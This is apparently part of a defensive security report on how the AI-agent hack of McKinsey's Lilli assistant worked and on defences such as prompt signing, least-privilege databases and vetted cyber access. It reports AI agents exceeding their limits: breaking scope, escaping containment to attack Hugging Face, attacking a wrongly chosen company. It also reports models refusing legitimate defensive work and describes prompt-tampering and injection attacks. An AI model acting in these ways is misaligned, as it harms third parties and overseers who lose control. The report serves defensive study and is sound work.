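According to CodeWall, someone with write access to Lilli's system prompts could have made small changes that skewed financial models or risk assessments, which consultants would have trusted because they came from the firm's own tool. CodeWall says an attacker could also have deleted restrictions so that the assistant disclosed internal data or followed instructions hidden in documents. They could even have told it to include confidential information in its answers, which staff might then have copied into emails and client documents.

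CodeWall tried none of these. Altered advice is probably the hardest to notice, because language models make mistakes anyway and a slightly wrong estimate would look like another one. Leaking information through answers is less reliable, because the intruder would need employees to pass the information to somewhere the intruder could read it, unless the assistant had a tool that could send it out directly.

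Deleting a restriction from the prompt matters only if nothing else enforces it. Suppose a prompt tells an assistant not to discuss salaries. Deleting that instruction exposes the salary records if nothing else protects them, but it changes very little if the server checks each employee's permissions before fetching a record.

An altered system prompt also reaches more people than a malicious instruction in one document, because it applies to every conversation that uses the prompt. Lilli handled 500,000 prompts a month, so a change to instructions that all its users shared could have affected about 117,000 answers in a week.

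### Whether a changed prompt leaves a trace

CodeWall says a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" because no files change and no process behaves unusually. Kiledjian considers this too absolute. He argues that detecting the change depends on database audit logs, version history for the configuration, and monitoring for unusual behaviour.

Kiledjian is right about the general claim. CodeWall's description fits monitoring of a server's files and programs, since editing a database row changes neither. But a database can record each change to a table, with the time and the account that made it. The web server may have logged the request, and the previous night's backup would contain the old prompt.

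Many databases log every change only if the owner turns that feature on, and a log kept in the same database is of little use if the intruder can edit it too. The application should therefore send its logs to a separate system, where it can add entries but not alter existing ones.

Neither company has said whether Lilli's database kept such a log. McKinsey's investigators must have had some records, but these may have covered requests to the server and not changes to the prompts. CodeWall didn't try editing a prompt, so it has no direct evidence that an edit would have gone unrecorded.

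### Defences for the prompt layer

Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends access controls, versioning, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts, along with a way to reverse unauthorised changes.

The most direct defence is to separate the permission to read prompts from the permission to change them. A chat application reads its prompts constantly but rarely needs to edit them. The owner can give the application's database account read-only access to the prompts and have a few editors make changes through a separate service. SQL injection in the chat application could then reveal a prompt but not alter it. Storing the prompts outside the main database goes further, because a flaw in that database then need not expose them at all. Neither measure stops an intruder who steals an editor's login.

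Reviewed versions help with that. If a second person has to approve each change, one stolen login or one malicious employee is not enough to make one. The version history also shows what changed and when, and gives the owner a good version to restore. D'Angelo advises owners to look for prompts, routing rules and retrieval policies that they store as editable rows instead of managing as controlled configuration. But review does not protect a live copy that an intruder can edit after approval.

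To detect tampering, *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for protecting AI agents, would compute a hash for each prompt and verify it before the model reads the text. The application could reject a prompt that fails and log the request for investigators. But if the hash is made without a secret key and stored beside the prompt, an intruder who can edit both can replace the hash with one that matches the altered prompt.

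A digital signature avoids this problem. The review system signs the approved prompt with a secret key, and the application checks the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. An intruder who controls only the database can change the prompt but cannot sign the changed version. The signature should cover the prompt's name and version number, and the application should get the current version number from somewhere the intruder cannot write. Otherwise, the intruder could bring back an old prompt with a valid signature, or use one assistant's prompt in another. Someone who controls the application server could still skip the check.

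A signature shows only that the text has not changed since somebody signed it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested this limit in systems where one agent passes a signed list of requirements to others. With the model gpt-oss-20b, planting a misleading line before the signing step raised the share of unsafe outcomes from 11.1% to 63.9%. In all 23 unsafe cases, the signed list was already corrupt. The paper concludes that the requirements must come from a trusted source or be checked before the system signs them.

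Change alerts limit how long tampering lasts. A separate program can compare the live prompts with the approved versions every few minutes and alert someone if they differ. At Lilli's average rate of use, even an hourly comparison would limit the number of affected answers to about 700 before the alert. Wharton advises owners to ask after any incident whether the model's behaviour changed and whether they need to recheck its answers. With a version history, they could identify which answers to recheck.

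Owners should also keep passwords, keys and confidential facts out of prompts, because a model may repeat its instructions and an intruder may read them in the database. CodeWall reported that anyone with a valid login could read the system prompt of Bain's chatbot. A prompt without secrets still reveals how the assistant works, but it does not give someone who reads it access to another system.

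Retrieved documents are harder to protect. People can review Lilli's 95 configurations one by one, but not the 3.68 million passages in its document store. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose a chain of hashes for material that changes while a system runs. In a basic chain, if *m*ᵢ is the latest piece of text and *H* is the hash function, the new entry is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *m*ᵢ)

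Each entry depends on the one before it, so changing an early piece of text makes every later entry invalid. The chain reveals tampering as long as the intruder cannot rewrite all of it, but it cannot show that a document was trustworthy when it arrived. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their full system, which has several other defences, detected every attack in a test of six attack categories, with no false alarms. They ran the test themselves on attacks they considered representative, and Rajagopalan works for a security company, so an independent test would be more convincing.

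Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a filter that checks users' messages for prompt injection will not detect an edit to the database. But many attacks affect more than one layer. An altered prompt changes the answers, so an owner who regularly asks the assistant the same test questions may notice the difference.

### Defences for the tool layer

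The tool layer needs ordinary application security, starting with authentication on every endpoint. At Lilli, 22 of just over 200 endpoints lacked it. An owner can make authentication the default, so that developers need an exception to leave it out. A simple program can also request each endpoint without a login and flag any that accept the request. Databases need the same protection. Wharton describes three databases without passwords that exposed 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the AI assistants of Sears Home Services, a repair company.

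Authentication does not stop someone who has a working login, as CodeWall's agent did at Bain. The application therefore also has to handle input safely. It should pass values separately and check field names against a fixed list, since the database needs the names before it can prepare the command. For a library catalogue that lets readers choose what to search by, the program might look like this:

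```
columns = { "author": "author", "title": "title", "year": "published" }

column = columns[field]        (stop if the field is not in the list)
query  = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE " + column + " = ?"
                               with the reader's value passed separately
```

The program uses the reader's choice only to look up an entry in the developer's own list, and the text in the command comes from that list, so it does not matter what else the reader sends. OWASP considers it a sign of poor design if user input decides table or column names, and suggests a full rewrite where time allows. It strongly discourages relying on escaping, which means altering special characters to make them harmless, because escaping is not guaranteed to stop every injection. Kiledjian advises owners to review any application that accepts field names that vary, including applications that use other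 kinds of database or generate their queries automatically.

Database accounts with limited permissions reduce the damage when one of these measures fails. OWASP gives the example of a website whose login page only needs to read usernames and passwords, while its sign-up page needs to add new ones. If each page has its own database account with only those permissions, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the login page cannot use it to create a user. A database can also offer a view, which shows an account only some columns or rows of a table. OWASP advises owners to start from what each account needs, and rarely if ever to let an application's account create or delete tables.

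Limiting the assistant's account is still not enough when the assistant serves many people, because the account must be able to read everybody's records. If an employee asks for a colleague's record, the database will accept the request because it comes from the assistant's account. The server therefore has to apply the employee's own permissions to each tool call and document search. It should do so before the text reaches the model, because once a confidential passage is in the model's context, only the model's behaviour keeps it out of the answer.

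The server can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying an invoice or deleting a file. The approval request should show the actual recipient and amount, because the model's description of the action may be wrong. Owners have to limit how many actions need approval, since people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them.

### Why prompt injection has no standard fix

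These controls matter more because nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. David C makes this case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He worries that people with web security experience will expect a fix like the one for SQL injection.

He argues that the fix for SQL injection works because a database treats commands and values as different things. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. For example, an employer might ask a model to assess job applications, and one applicant might hide a sentence in their application telling the model to approve it. The model receives the employer's request and the hidden sentence as text in the same prompt.

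A fixed list of valid inputs does not solve the problem either. Such a list can cover the few field names in a catalogue, but nobody can list every valid letter or CV in advance. David C also warns against filters that block known malicious phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

Training models to ignore instructions planted in outside text, and marking that text clearly as data, reduces the risk. But even a small failure rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If a model resisted 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The true figure could be lower, because real attempts are not independent and a model that resists one version of an instruction may resist most similar ones.

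David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own on their behalf. He advises owners to assume that this can happen and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model.

He recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. If *U* is the set of actions that the user may take, and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the sets that the authors of the outside material may take, the model may take only the actions in

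*U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

The set of actions the model may take can only shrink as it reads more. A finance manager's assistant that reads a supplier's letter could summarise the letter but not make a payment, because the supplier could not have made one. This restriction also limits jobs that companies want an assistant to do, such as checking an invoice against a contract. One way around this is to let a model without tools extract the invoice number and amount, and have ordinary software look them up and check them. An attacker could still influence those two values, but could not add a new action.

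The NCSC also recommends monitoring. David C notes that an attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. Owners should consider recording the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. But these records contain private conversations, so they need the same protection as the rest of the data.

SQL injection also shows that developers don't always apply a known fix. David C writes that the flaw is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt safer methods. Yet in 2026 it appeared in AI systems at McKinsey and Bain, and in LiteLLM, widely used software for connecting to models (the attacks on it are described below).

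### Measured flaws in agent software

In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) collected 72 published flaws from 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. These include flaws that let an attacker inject SQL, run unauthorised commands or read files outside the permitted folder, and some that require the attacker to influence the model's decisions. For each flaw, they set up the vulnerable version of the software and wrote a program to check whether an attack had worked.

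In 59 of the 72 cases, the attacker's input arrives directly, for example through an API or a user's question. In the other 13, it arrives in something the agent reads, such as a retrieved document. A filter that examined only retrieved documents would miss the direct inputs, which account for 82% of all the cases.

GPT_Academic accounts for 22 of the flaws, while OpenHands and RAGFlow have one each. The researchers could include only published flaws that they could reproduce, so these counts do not measure how safe each project is or how common flaws are in agent software as a whole.

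The researchers then used the collection to test how well agents could audit such software for its owner. The agents could read the source code but had to attack through the same routes as an outsider. The researchers' own system, also called AgentXploit, found and exploited an average of 59.3% of the flaws over three runs. OpenAI's Codex managed 38.4% with the same underlying model. Its score rose to 46.3% when it could use as many tokens as AgentXploit, so more than a third of AgentXploit's lead came from using more tokens.

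The GPT_Academic cases also raised the scores. In one run, AgentXploit solved 24 of the 50 cases from the other projects (48%) and Codex solved 14 (28%). Both used GPT-5.1-Codex, which is an old model, so a current one would probably find more. But all the flaws had been public since 2025 or earlier, and the model may have seen some of them in training. An owner can reasonably use such an agent as one check before release, but a clean report does not prove that the software is safe.

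### Attacks on gateways and agent builders

Attackers have already exploited flaws in this kind of software. LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that forwards a company's requests to different model providers and stores the keys for those providers. In April 2026, its developers announced a SQL injection flaw that outsiders could exploit without logging in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the code that checks callers' keys put the caller's key into the text of a database query instead of passing it separately.

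Requiring authentication everywhere would not have prevented this, because the flaw was in the authentication check itself. Any such check has to process input from callers before identifying them, so it should use a database account that can only look up callers' keys.

Stored provider keys make a gateway an attractive target. According to the security company Sysdig, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), one database row often holds a company's OpenAI key, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a login for Amazon's cloud service. Sysdig observed an attacker who targeted these credentials and the gateway's configuration but apparently ignored the tables of users and teams.

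Sysdig saw the first attempt on 26 April, 36 hours after the flaw appeared in a global database of security warnings. LiteLLM's developers had released the fix on 19 April and published their own warning the next day, so an owner who installed updates within six days would have had the fix before this attempt. Most organisations are much slower, with a median of 43 days according to Verizon.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May, twelve days after the first attempt to exploit it, and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. The list helps owners decide which repairs are most urgent, but those who wait for a flaw to be listed before fixing it will often be late.

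Programs for building agents have had similar problems. Langflow, which lets people assemble an agent from blocks on a screen, had a flaw that let outsiders run their own code without logging in, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that Sysdig's decoy servers recorded the first attempts to exploit it in March, less than a day after the announcement.

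Flowise, a comparable program, had at least three flaws that attackers exploited. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise on the public internet. The number open to attack was presumably lower, because some owners would have installed the fix. At the time, VulnCheck had seen attacks from only one address.

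These attacks continued into September, when CISA added seven more entries to its list of exploited flaws, including some in LiteLLM and other software that AI systems use (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

The attacks show that criminals want access to AI infrastructure, but not necessarily that they used agents. Sysdig describes an attacker who knew LiteLLM's database well, but a person could have learned this by reading the public code. The evidence of agents is stronger for MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that attackers' agents took 11 minutes to find a previously unknown flaw in the tool.

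### Testing agents as targets

An owner who runs an agent to look for flaws also has to protect the agent. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) audited 12 popular open-source agents for penetration testing. They assumed that an attacker controlled only the system under test. With 10 of the 12 agents, the attacker could take over the computer of the person running the agent.

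This matters even to owners who test only their own systems, because an intruder may already be inside one of them. A testing agent reads whatever the target returns, and it has powerful tools and often valuable keys. The researchers misled agents running on leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, without relying on an explicit prompt injection, so a filter for suspicious instructions would probably not have been enough.

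The weaknesses in the surrounding software made the damage much worse. Three of the agents ran directly on the user's computer without isolation. Most of the others ran their tools in a container but gave it more access than it needed. The two exceptions were STRIX and Artemis (apparently the agent from the university trial), though an attacker could still steal Artemis's keys for the model provider. The audit used each agent's strongest available security settings, so careless configuration does not explain the results.

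Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if the model were malicious. The part that runs commands should hold no valuable keys, reach only the systems in scope, and be unable to change the part that controls it. This design also protects against mistakes that no attacker caused, such as an agent misreading its scope. The research is also dual use, because the researchers have released a tool that uses their findings to defend servers against intruders' agents.

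### Where controls would have limited the Lilli flaw

The Lilli case is useful for comparing these defences because CodeWall describes several steps where one of them could have helped. The table relies on CodeWall's account being accurate.

| Step in CodeWall's account | Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds documentation for over 200 endpoints | A login for the documentation | The search takes longer, but the endpoints remain reachable |
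| One endpoint accepts a request without a login | Authentication by default | An outsider gets no further, but someone with a stolen login does |
| The server puts field names into a database command | A fixed list of field names | The injection fails |
| Error messages reveal the shape of the query | General error messages, with details only in a private log | The agent has fewer clues, but the flaw remains |
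| The database account can read messages and user accounts | An account that can only add search records | The intruder can add false records but not read the messages |
| The database account can also write to the prompts | Read-only access to prompts, and a signature check | The application does not use an altered prompt |

The fixed list would have been the easiest complete fix for this flaw, since it takes only a few lines of code. But a developer would add it only after realising that field names are dangerous, and apparently nobody at McKinsey did. The narrow database account is the better general protection because it limits the damage from flaws that nobody has thought of. It would have helped a great deal here, since the endpoint only had to save search queries.

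A rough calculation shows how much the database account's privileges matter. Suppose that one endpoint in ten lacks authentication, as in Lilli, one in ten handles input unsafely, and one in ten uses a database account with too many privileges. If these faults are independent, one endpoint in a thousand has all three, and an application with 200 endpoints has about an 18% chance of containing at least one such endpoint. If all the endpoints share one powerful account, only the other two faults have to coincide, and the chance rises to about 87%. The rates for unsafe input handling and excessive privileges are invented, but applications commonly use one account for all their endpoints.

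Filters for prompt injection would not have stopped the agent at any of these steps, because it never had to trick Lilli's model. The signature check would have protected the prompts but none of the 46.5 million messages. An owner who could make only one change to the database should therefore narrow the account's permissions.

### Which defences researchers have tested

Passing values separately and taking field names from a fixed list work by design, provided developers apply them everywhere. An owner can check that they do by examining the code.

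Other defences need to be tested in experiments, because they restrict useful work as well as attacks. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the security settings of six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. They gave the agents 23 programming tasks, planted misleading or malicious material in the agents' working environment, and compared runs with each setting on and off. All six agents used the same model, GLM-5.2, across 2,500 runs.

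| Setting | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic approval of actions | 95.6% | 29.2% | Fewer completed |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | Down 24.5 percentage points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | Down 34 percentage points |

The rows involve different attacks, so their starting rates are not comparable, but network isolation seems to offer a much better trade-off than read-only mode. For every 100 runs, network isolation prevented attacks in 56 and reduced completed tasks by about 25, while read-only mode prevented attacks in fewer than 8 and reduced completed tasks by 34. Lists of permitted commands also reduced attacks, with only a small loss of useful work. Lists of forbidden commands reduced attacks too, and agents completed slightly more tasks.

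The approval result supports keeping a barrier before risky actions, but it measures a software setting, not human judgement. Employees who see many requests might approve some harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues also found cases in which an agent achieved a forbidden result through permitted actions, so an owner has to test whether a restriction prevents the result itself or only blocks one command that leads to it.

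Many products leave such protections off until the user turns them on. The researchers checked 40 coding agents for ten kinds of protection and confirmed that the protection was present in 205 of the 400 pairings. About half of these confirmed protections were opt-in. They could not tell whether the protection was present in another 112 pairings, often because the company had not published enough about its product.

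A company's chat assistant may need the network less than a coding agent does, and its users' documents more, so the percentages will not apply to it directly. Its owner could still use the method by running the same tasks with each restriction on and off, and counting both the attacks and the completed work.

There is much less evidence for measures that protect stored prompts. Wharton and Kiledjian both recommend versioning and integrity checks for sound reasons, but neither gives measurements of how well these work in a company. Signatures have had some testing, but mostly by the people who proposed them or on artificial tasks. The NCSC's rule about reducing a model's permissions is sensible, but David C gives no figures for how many attacks it prevents or how much useful work it blocks.

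An owner can fill part of this gap with little effort. One person could make a harmless edit to a stored prompt on a copy of the system, without telling the security staff, and measure how long the staff take to notice.

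## Who may run these agents, and on what: access limits, permission and disclosure

An owner who wants to test a website and an intruder who wants to break into it can send a language model the same request. Only the owner has permission, but the model cannot verify who sent the request from the text alone, because an intruder can also write "this is my company's site".

A developer could ask for better evidence of permission, such as a code the user publishes on the site. Search engines use this check before showing someone a site's private statistics. But an intruder who had already broken in could pass it, and a consultant with a valid contract might not be able to publish the code. Even a company that controls the site may need another firm's agreement if it stores that firm's data.

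If owners and intruders send the same words, a filter that examines only the words will block the same share of both. Let *m* be the share of requests that come from intruders, *H* the harm that blocking one intruder prevents, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking one legitimate tester. Blocking every such request is worthwhile only if

*mH* > (1 − *m*)*B*

If one request in a hundred comes from an intruder, refusing makes sense only if *H* is more than 99 times *B*. If developers vet their users, and only one vetted user in 10,000 is an intruder, *H* has to be more than 9,999 times *B*. It can therefore make sense to refuse a request from the public and accept the same request from a vetted user.

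### Refusals, filters and vetted access

Developers train their models to refuse some security requests, and they run separate filters that can block a request or an answer. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the filters on its generally available models "block most cyber work".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how answers vary with the user's level of access. The request was for a working demonstration of React2Shell, the published flaw that the Bissa scanner exploited. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help find vulnerable software instead. The version for vetted defenders wrote the demonstration but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which required stronger vetting, agreed to do both. This kind of vetting checks the user much more thoroughly than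 the target. The published request named a website but gave no evidence of who owned it, so permission rested on what OpenAI knew about the account holder.

In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and simulated attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two levels on high-risk requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual filters and 2.0% with Blue access, which removes those filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI chose requests that its ordinary models would probably refuse, so these figures are a poor guide to routine work such as reviewing code.

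Developers initially give the fewest users access to their most capable models. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. OpenAI says that researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unreported flaws in Firefox. Shao also reports that Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber filters.

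Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries when it expanded Project Glasswing, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. The company said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it could not yet release the model generally because no developer it knew of had safeguards that were both strong and precise enough.

Anthropic also runs a verification programme that more people can join. Since October it has had three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

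| Level | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating intrusions, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

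Anthropic's programme requires a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This is the programme's closest check on permission to test a target, but it relies on the applicant's own statement. Anthropic therefore also requires most users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Firms that test clients' systems need a separate approval, and products that let customers instruct the model directly cannot yet qualify.

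Vetting addresses misuse by people, but a legitimate user's agent can still attack the wrong system. The agents tested in ScopeBench broke their stated limits in 39% of runs. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set. It also advises Daybreak users to specify the permitted systems and actions and to enforce those limits with software.

### What the restrictions cost defenders

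In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own models, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the real attack commands they submitted. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials it mentioned, inside the company.

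Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on commercial models, and it advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an incident. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, an article for an Australian law firm, Bloch gives similar advice and warns that filters which cannot recognise defensive work may slow defenders more than attackers. In this incident, the filters that blocked Hugging Face did not stop OpenAI's agents.

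Vetted access might have solved the problem, but Hugging Face does not say whether it had any. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. That is reasonable for planned work but slow during an intrusion that spreads over a weekend, as this one did, so defenders need to apply before an emergency.

Approval did not always end the refusals either. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on Android apps. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42.4%, although the researchers had Anthropic's verified access. They saw no refusals in the available records of the other three agents, which used models from OpenAI and Z.ai. Both Claude models fell under the programme's earlier version, which had a single level of access, so the October levels may work better. Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some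 mistaken blocks.

The problem goes beyond these two cases. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates. Refusals also make it harder for outsiders to measure risk. OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra in Yang and colleagues' business-logic tests. Claude refused Zhang's task in 66 runs, and 51 of those runs ended with the refusal. A low score can therefore mean that a model cannot carry out an attack or that it refuses to, and only inability would limit an intruder who obtained a less restricted version.

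### How much time restrictions buy

An attacker can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Access rules for the best closed models can therefore hold attackers back only until open-weight models match them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

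Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag behind the frontier at four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. These findings are compatible because the best closed models improved a great deal in a few months. The tests differ too much to show whether the gap widened from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

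Neither refusals nor price would hold an attacker back much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for comparable closed models. But the simulations had no active defenders, so an attack that worked in one might fail on a well-monitored network.

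The earlier inequality changes when intruders can use other models. If a share *s* of blocked intruders can do the same harm with another model, blocking prevents only (1 − *s*)*H*. For work that GLM-5.3 can do, *s* may be close to 1. If *s* is 0.9 and one request in a hundred comes from an intruder, *H* must exceed 990 times *B* for blocking to do more good than harm. Legitimate testers can switch models too, as Hugging Face did, so each mistaken refusal does less harm. But many companies will not have the hardware or staff ready to switch.

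*s* is much lower for abilities that only the newest models have. Restrictions should therefore focus on those abilities and loosen as open-weight models catch up. Refusing requests for older kinds of attack still helps somewhat, because not every attacker will bother to switch models. Monitoring is useful separately because it can reveal misuse, as it did with the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic detected.

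AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. With a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, would appear in October or November. AISI cautions that it could take longer, because open-weight developers may not repeat that model's unusually large jump.

Defenders have not made full use of that time, as the backlog of open-source repairs shows. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Restricted access gave some owners, such as Mozilla, a head start, but another six months would help slower projects only if someone also paid for the repairs.

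### Whether McKinsey had permitted the test

CodeWall justified its test of Lilli by citing McKinsey's public disclosure policy on HackerOne. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) says the hack was part of McKinsey's programme, which invites outsiders to test "designated" systems, but it does not show that Lilli was one of them.

Kiledjian objects, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, that neither CodeWall nor independent reporting has confirmed that Lilli's production systems were in scope. He adds that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to explore a production database. The public evidence favours his position. CodeWall or McKinsey could do much to settle the question by publishing the policy's list of systems as it stood on 28 February.

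McKinsey's later cooperation with CodeWall does not show that Lilli was in scope, because a company can welcome a report about a system it never invited anyone to test. Even if Lilli was in scope, reading employees' search histories may have gone beyond what the policy allowed, since programmes commonly ask testers to stop once they have confirmed a flaw.

CodeWall presented the agent's choice of McKinsey as evidence of the agent's autonomy. Price had asked a model for high-profile organisations with disclosure policies, so CodeWall had at least tried to limit the choice to firms that accept reports. Kiledjian still considers letting an agent choose its target a serious problem for operator control, authorisation and liability. An agent can easily check whether a policy exists, but deciding whether the policy covers a system it doesn't list requires judgement. An agent that gets this wrong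 attacks an organisation that never agreed to a test. Claude Opus 4.7 made a comparable mistake when it attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

A person could prevent most such mistakes by approving the target and its scope before the agent sends its first request. The approval would take a few minutes and need not slow the rest of the test. CodeWall has not said whether anyone reviewed McKinsey's scope before the agent started.

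### US and UK law on unauthorised testing

In the United States, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act has no general exception for security research, but in 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline to prosecute good-faith research. It defined this as testing that is designed to avoid harm and whose results are used primarily to make the systems or their users safer.

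That policy offers less protection than an exception in the Act would. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, or stop a company from suing a researcher. A company can sue under the Act if, for example, an intrusion caused it at least $5,000 in losses, and the cost of investigating counts towards that sum.

CodeWall could argue that it acted in good faith, because it reported the flaws the next day and says it kept access to a minimum. An opponent could point to the search histories CodeWall read and the publicity it gained. The 22 Lilli endpoints that required no login complicate the case. In 2022, in a dispute over data collected from LinkedIn, a US appeals court found that viewing web pages open to everyone probably does not count as access without authorisation. That reasoning might cover a visit to one of those endpoints, but it fits SQL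 injection much less well, because the tester makes the database do something its owner did not offer to the public.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter as written. A person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Authorisation means consent from someone entitled to control access, so good motives are not enough. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for good-faith research. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at adding one.

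In both countries, a disclosure policy can supply the authorisation. Under the UK Act, a tester who honestly but wrongly believed that a policy covered a system would also have a reasonable argument that they did not know the access was unauthorised. That argument would be weaker if they had never read the policy's scope.

Neither Act was written with agents in mind. Software cannot be convicted of a crime, so the natural reading is that an agent is a tool of the person who runs it. On that reading, an operator who sends an agent to break into a named company without permission is in much the same position as someone who uses a scanner. Letting the agent choose the target probably would not help the operator either. The UK Act does not require intent to target a particular computer, so someone who tells an agent to break into whatever it finds can still have the necessary intent.

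The outcome is less clear when the operator wanted something harmless. If someone asks an agent for an article and it uses SQL injection to get it, as in Truffle's experiment, a criminal case against that person would be difficult because they did not intend any unauthorised access. The site's owner might instead sue for negligence, arguing that the operator should have foreseen and prevented the attack. Published reports of agents doing this strengthen that argument, because an operator can no longer plausibly call the attack unforeseeable. A developer that knows its model behaves this way could face the same argument.

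Any such case would depend on records. In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators and litigants to ask under whose authority an agent acted, what permissions it had and whether its actions can be reconstructed from the logs. Even the company running the agent can find these questions hard to answer. OpenAI's agents left their test environment around 9 July, and Lowenstein Sandler's account suggests that OpenAI took roughly ten days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own testing. Bloch advises companies to define an agent's objectives, permissions and boundaries explicitly, because they cannot rely on it to follow unstated norms.

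### The timing of publication

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the owner and publishing only after a fix or an agreed delay. CodeWall published its Lilli post nine days after the discovery, and waited 19 days to publish in the BCG case and 32 in the Bain case.

Kiledjian considers nine days too short. Even after a quick fix, the owner still has to look for similar flaws and find out whether anyone else used the first one. Kiledjian notes that an early report by The Register, a technology news site, already included the result of McKinsey's forensic review, so the firm had made some progress on the second task by then.

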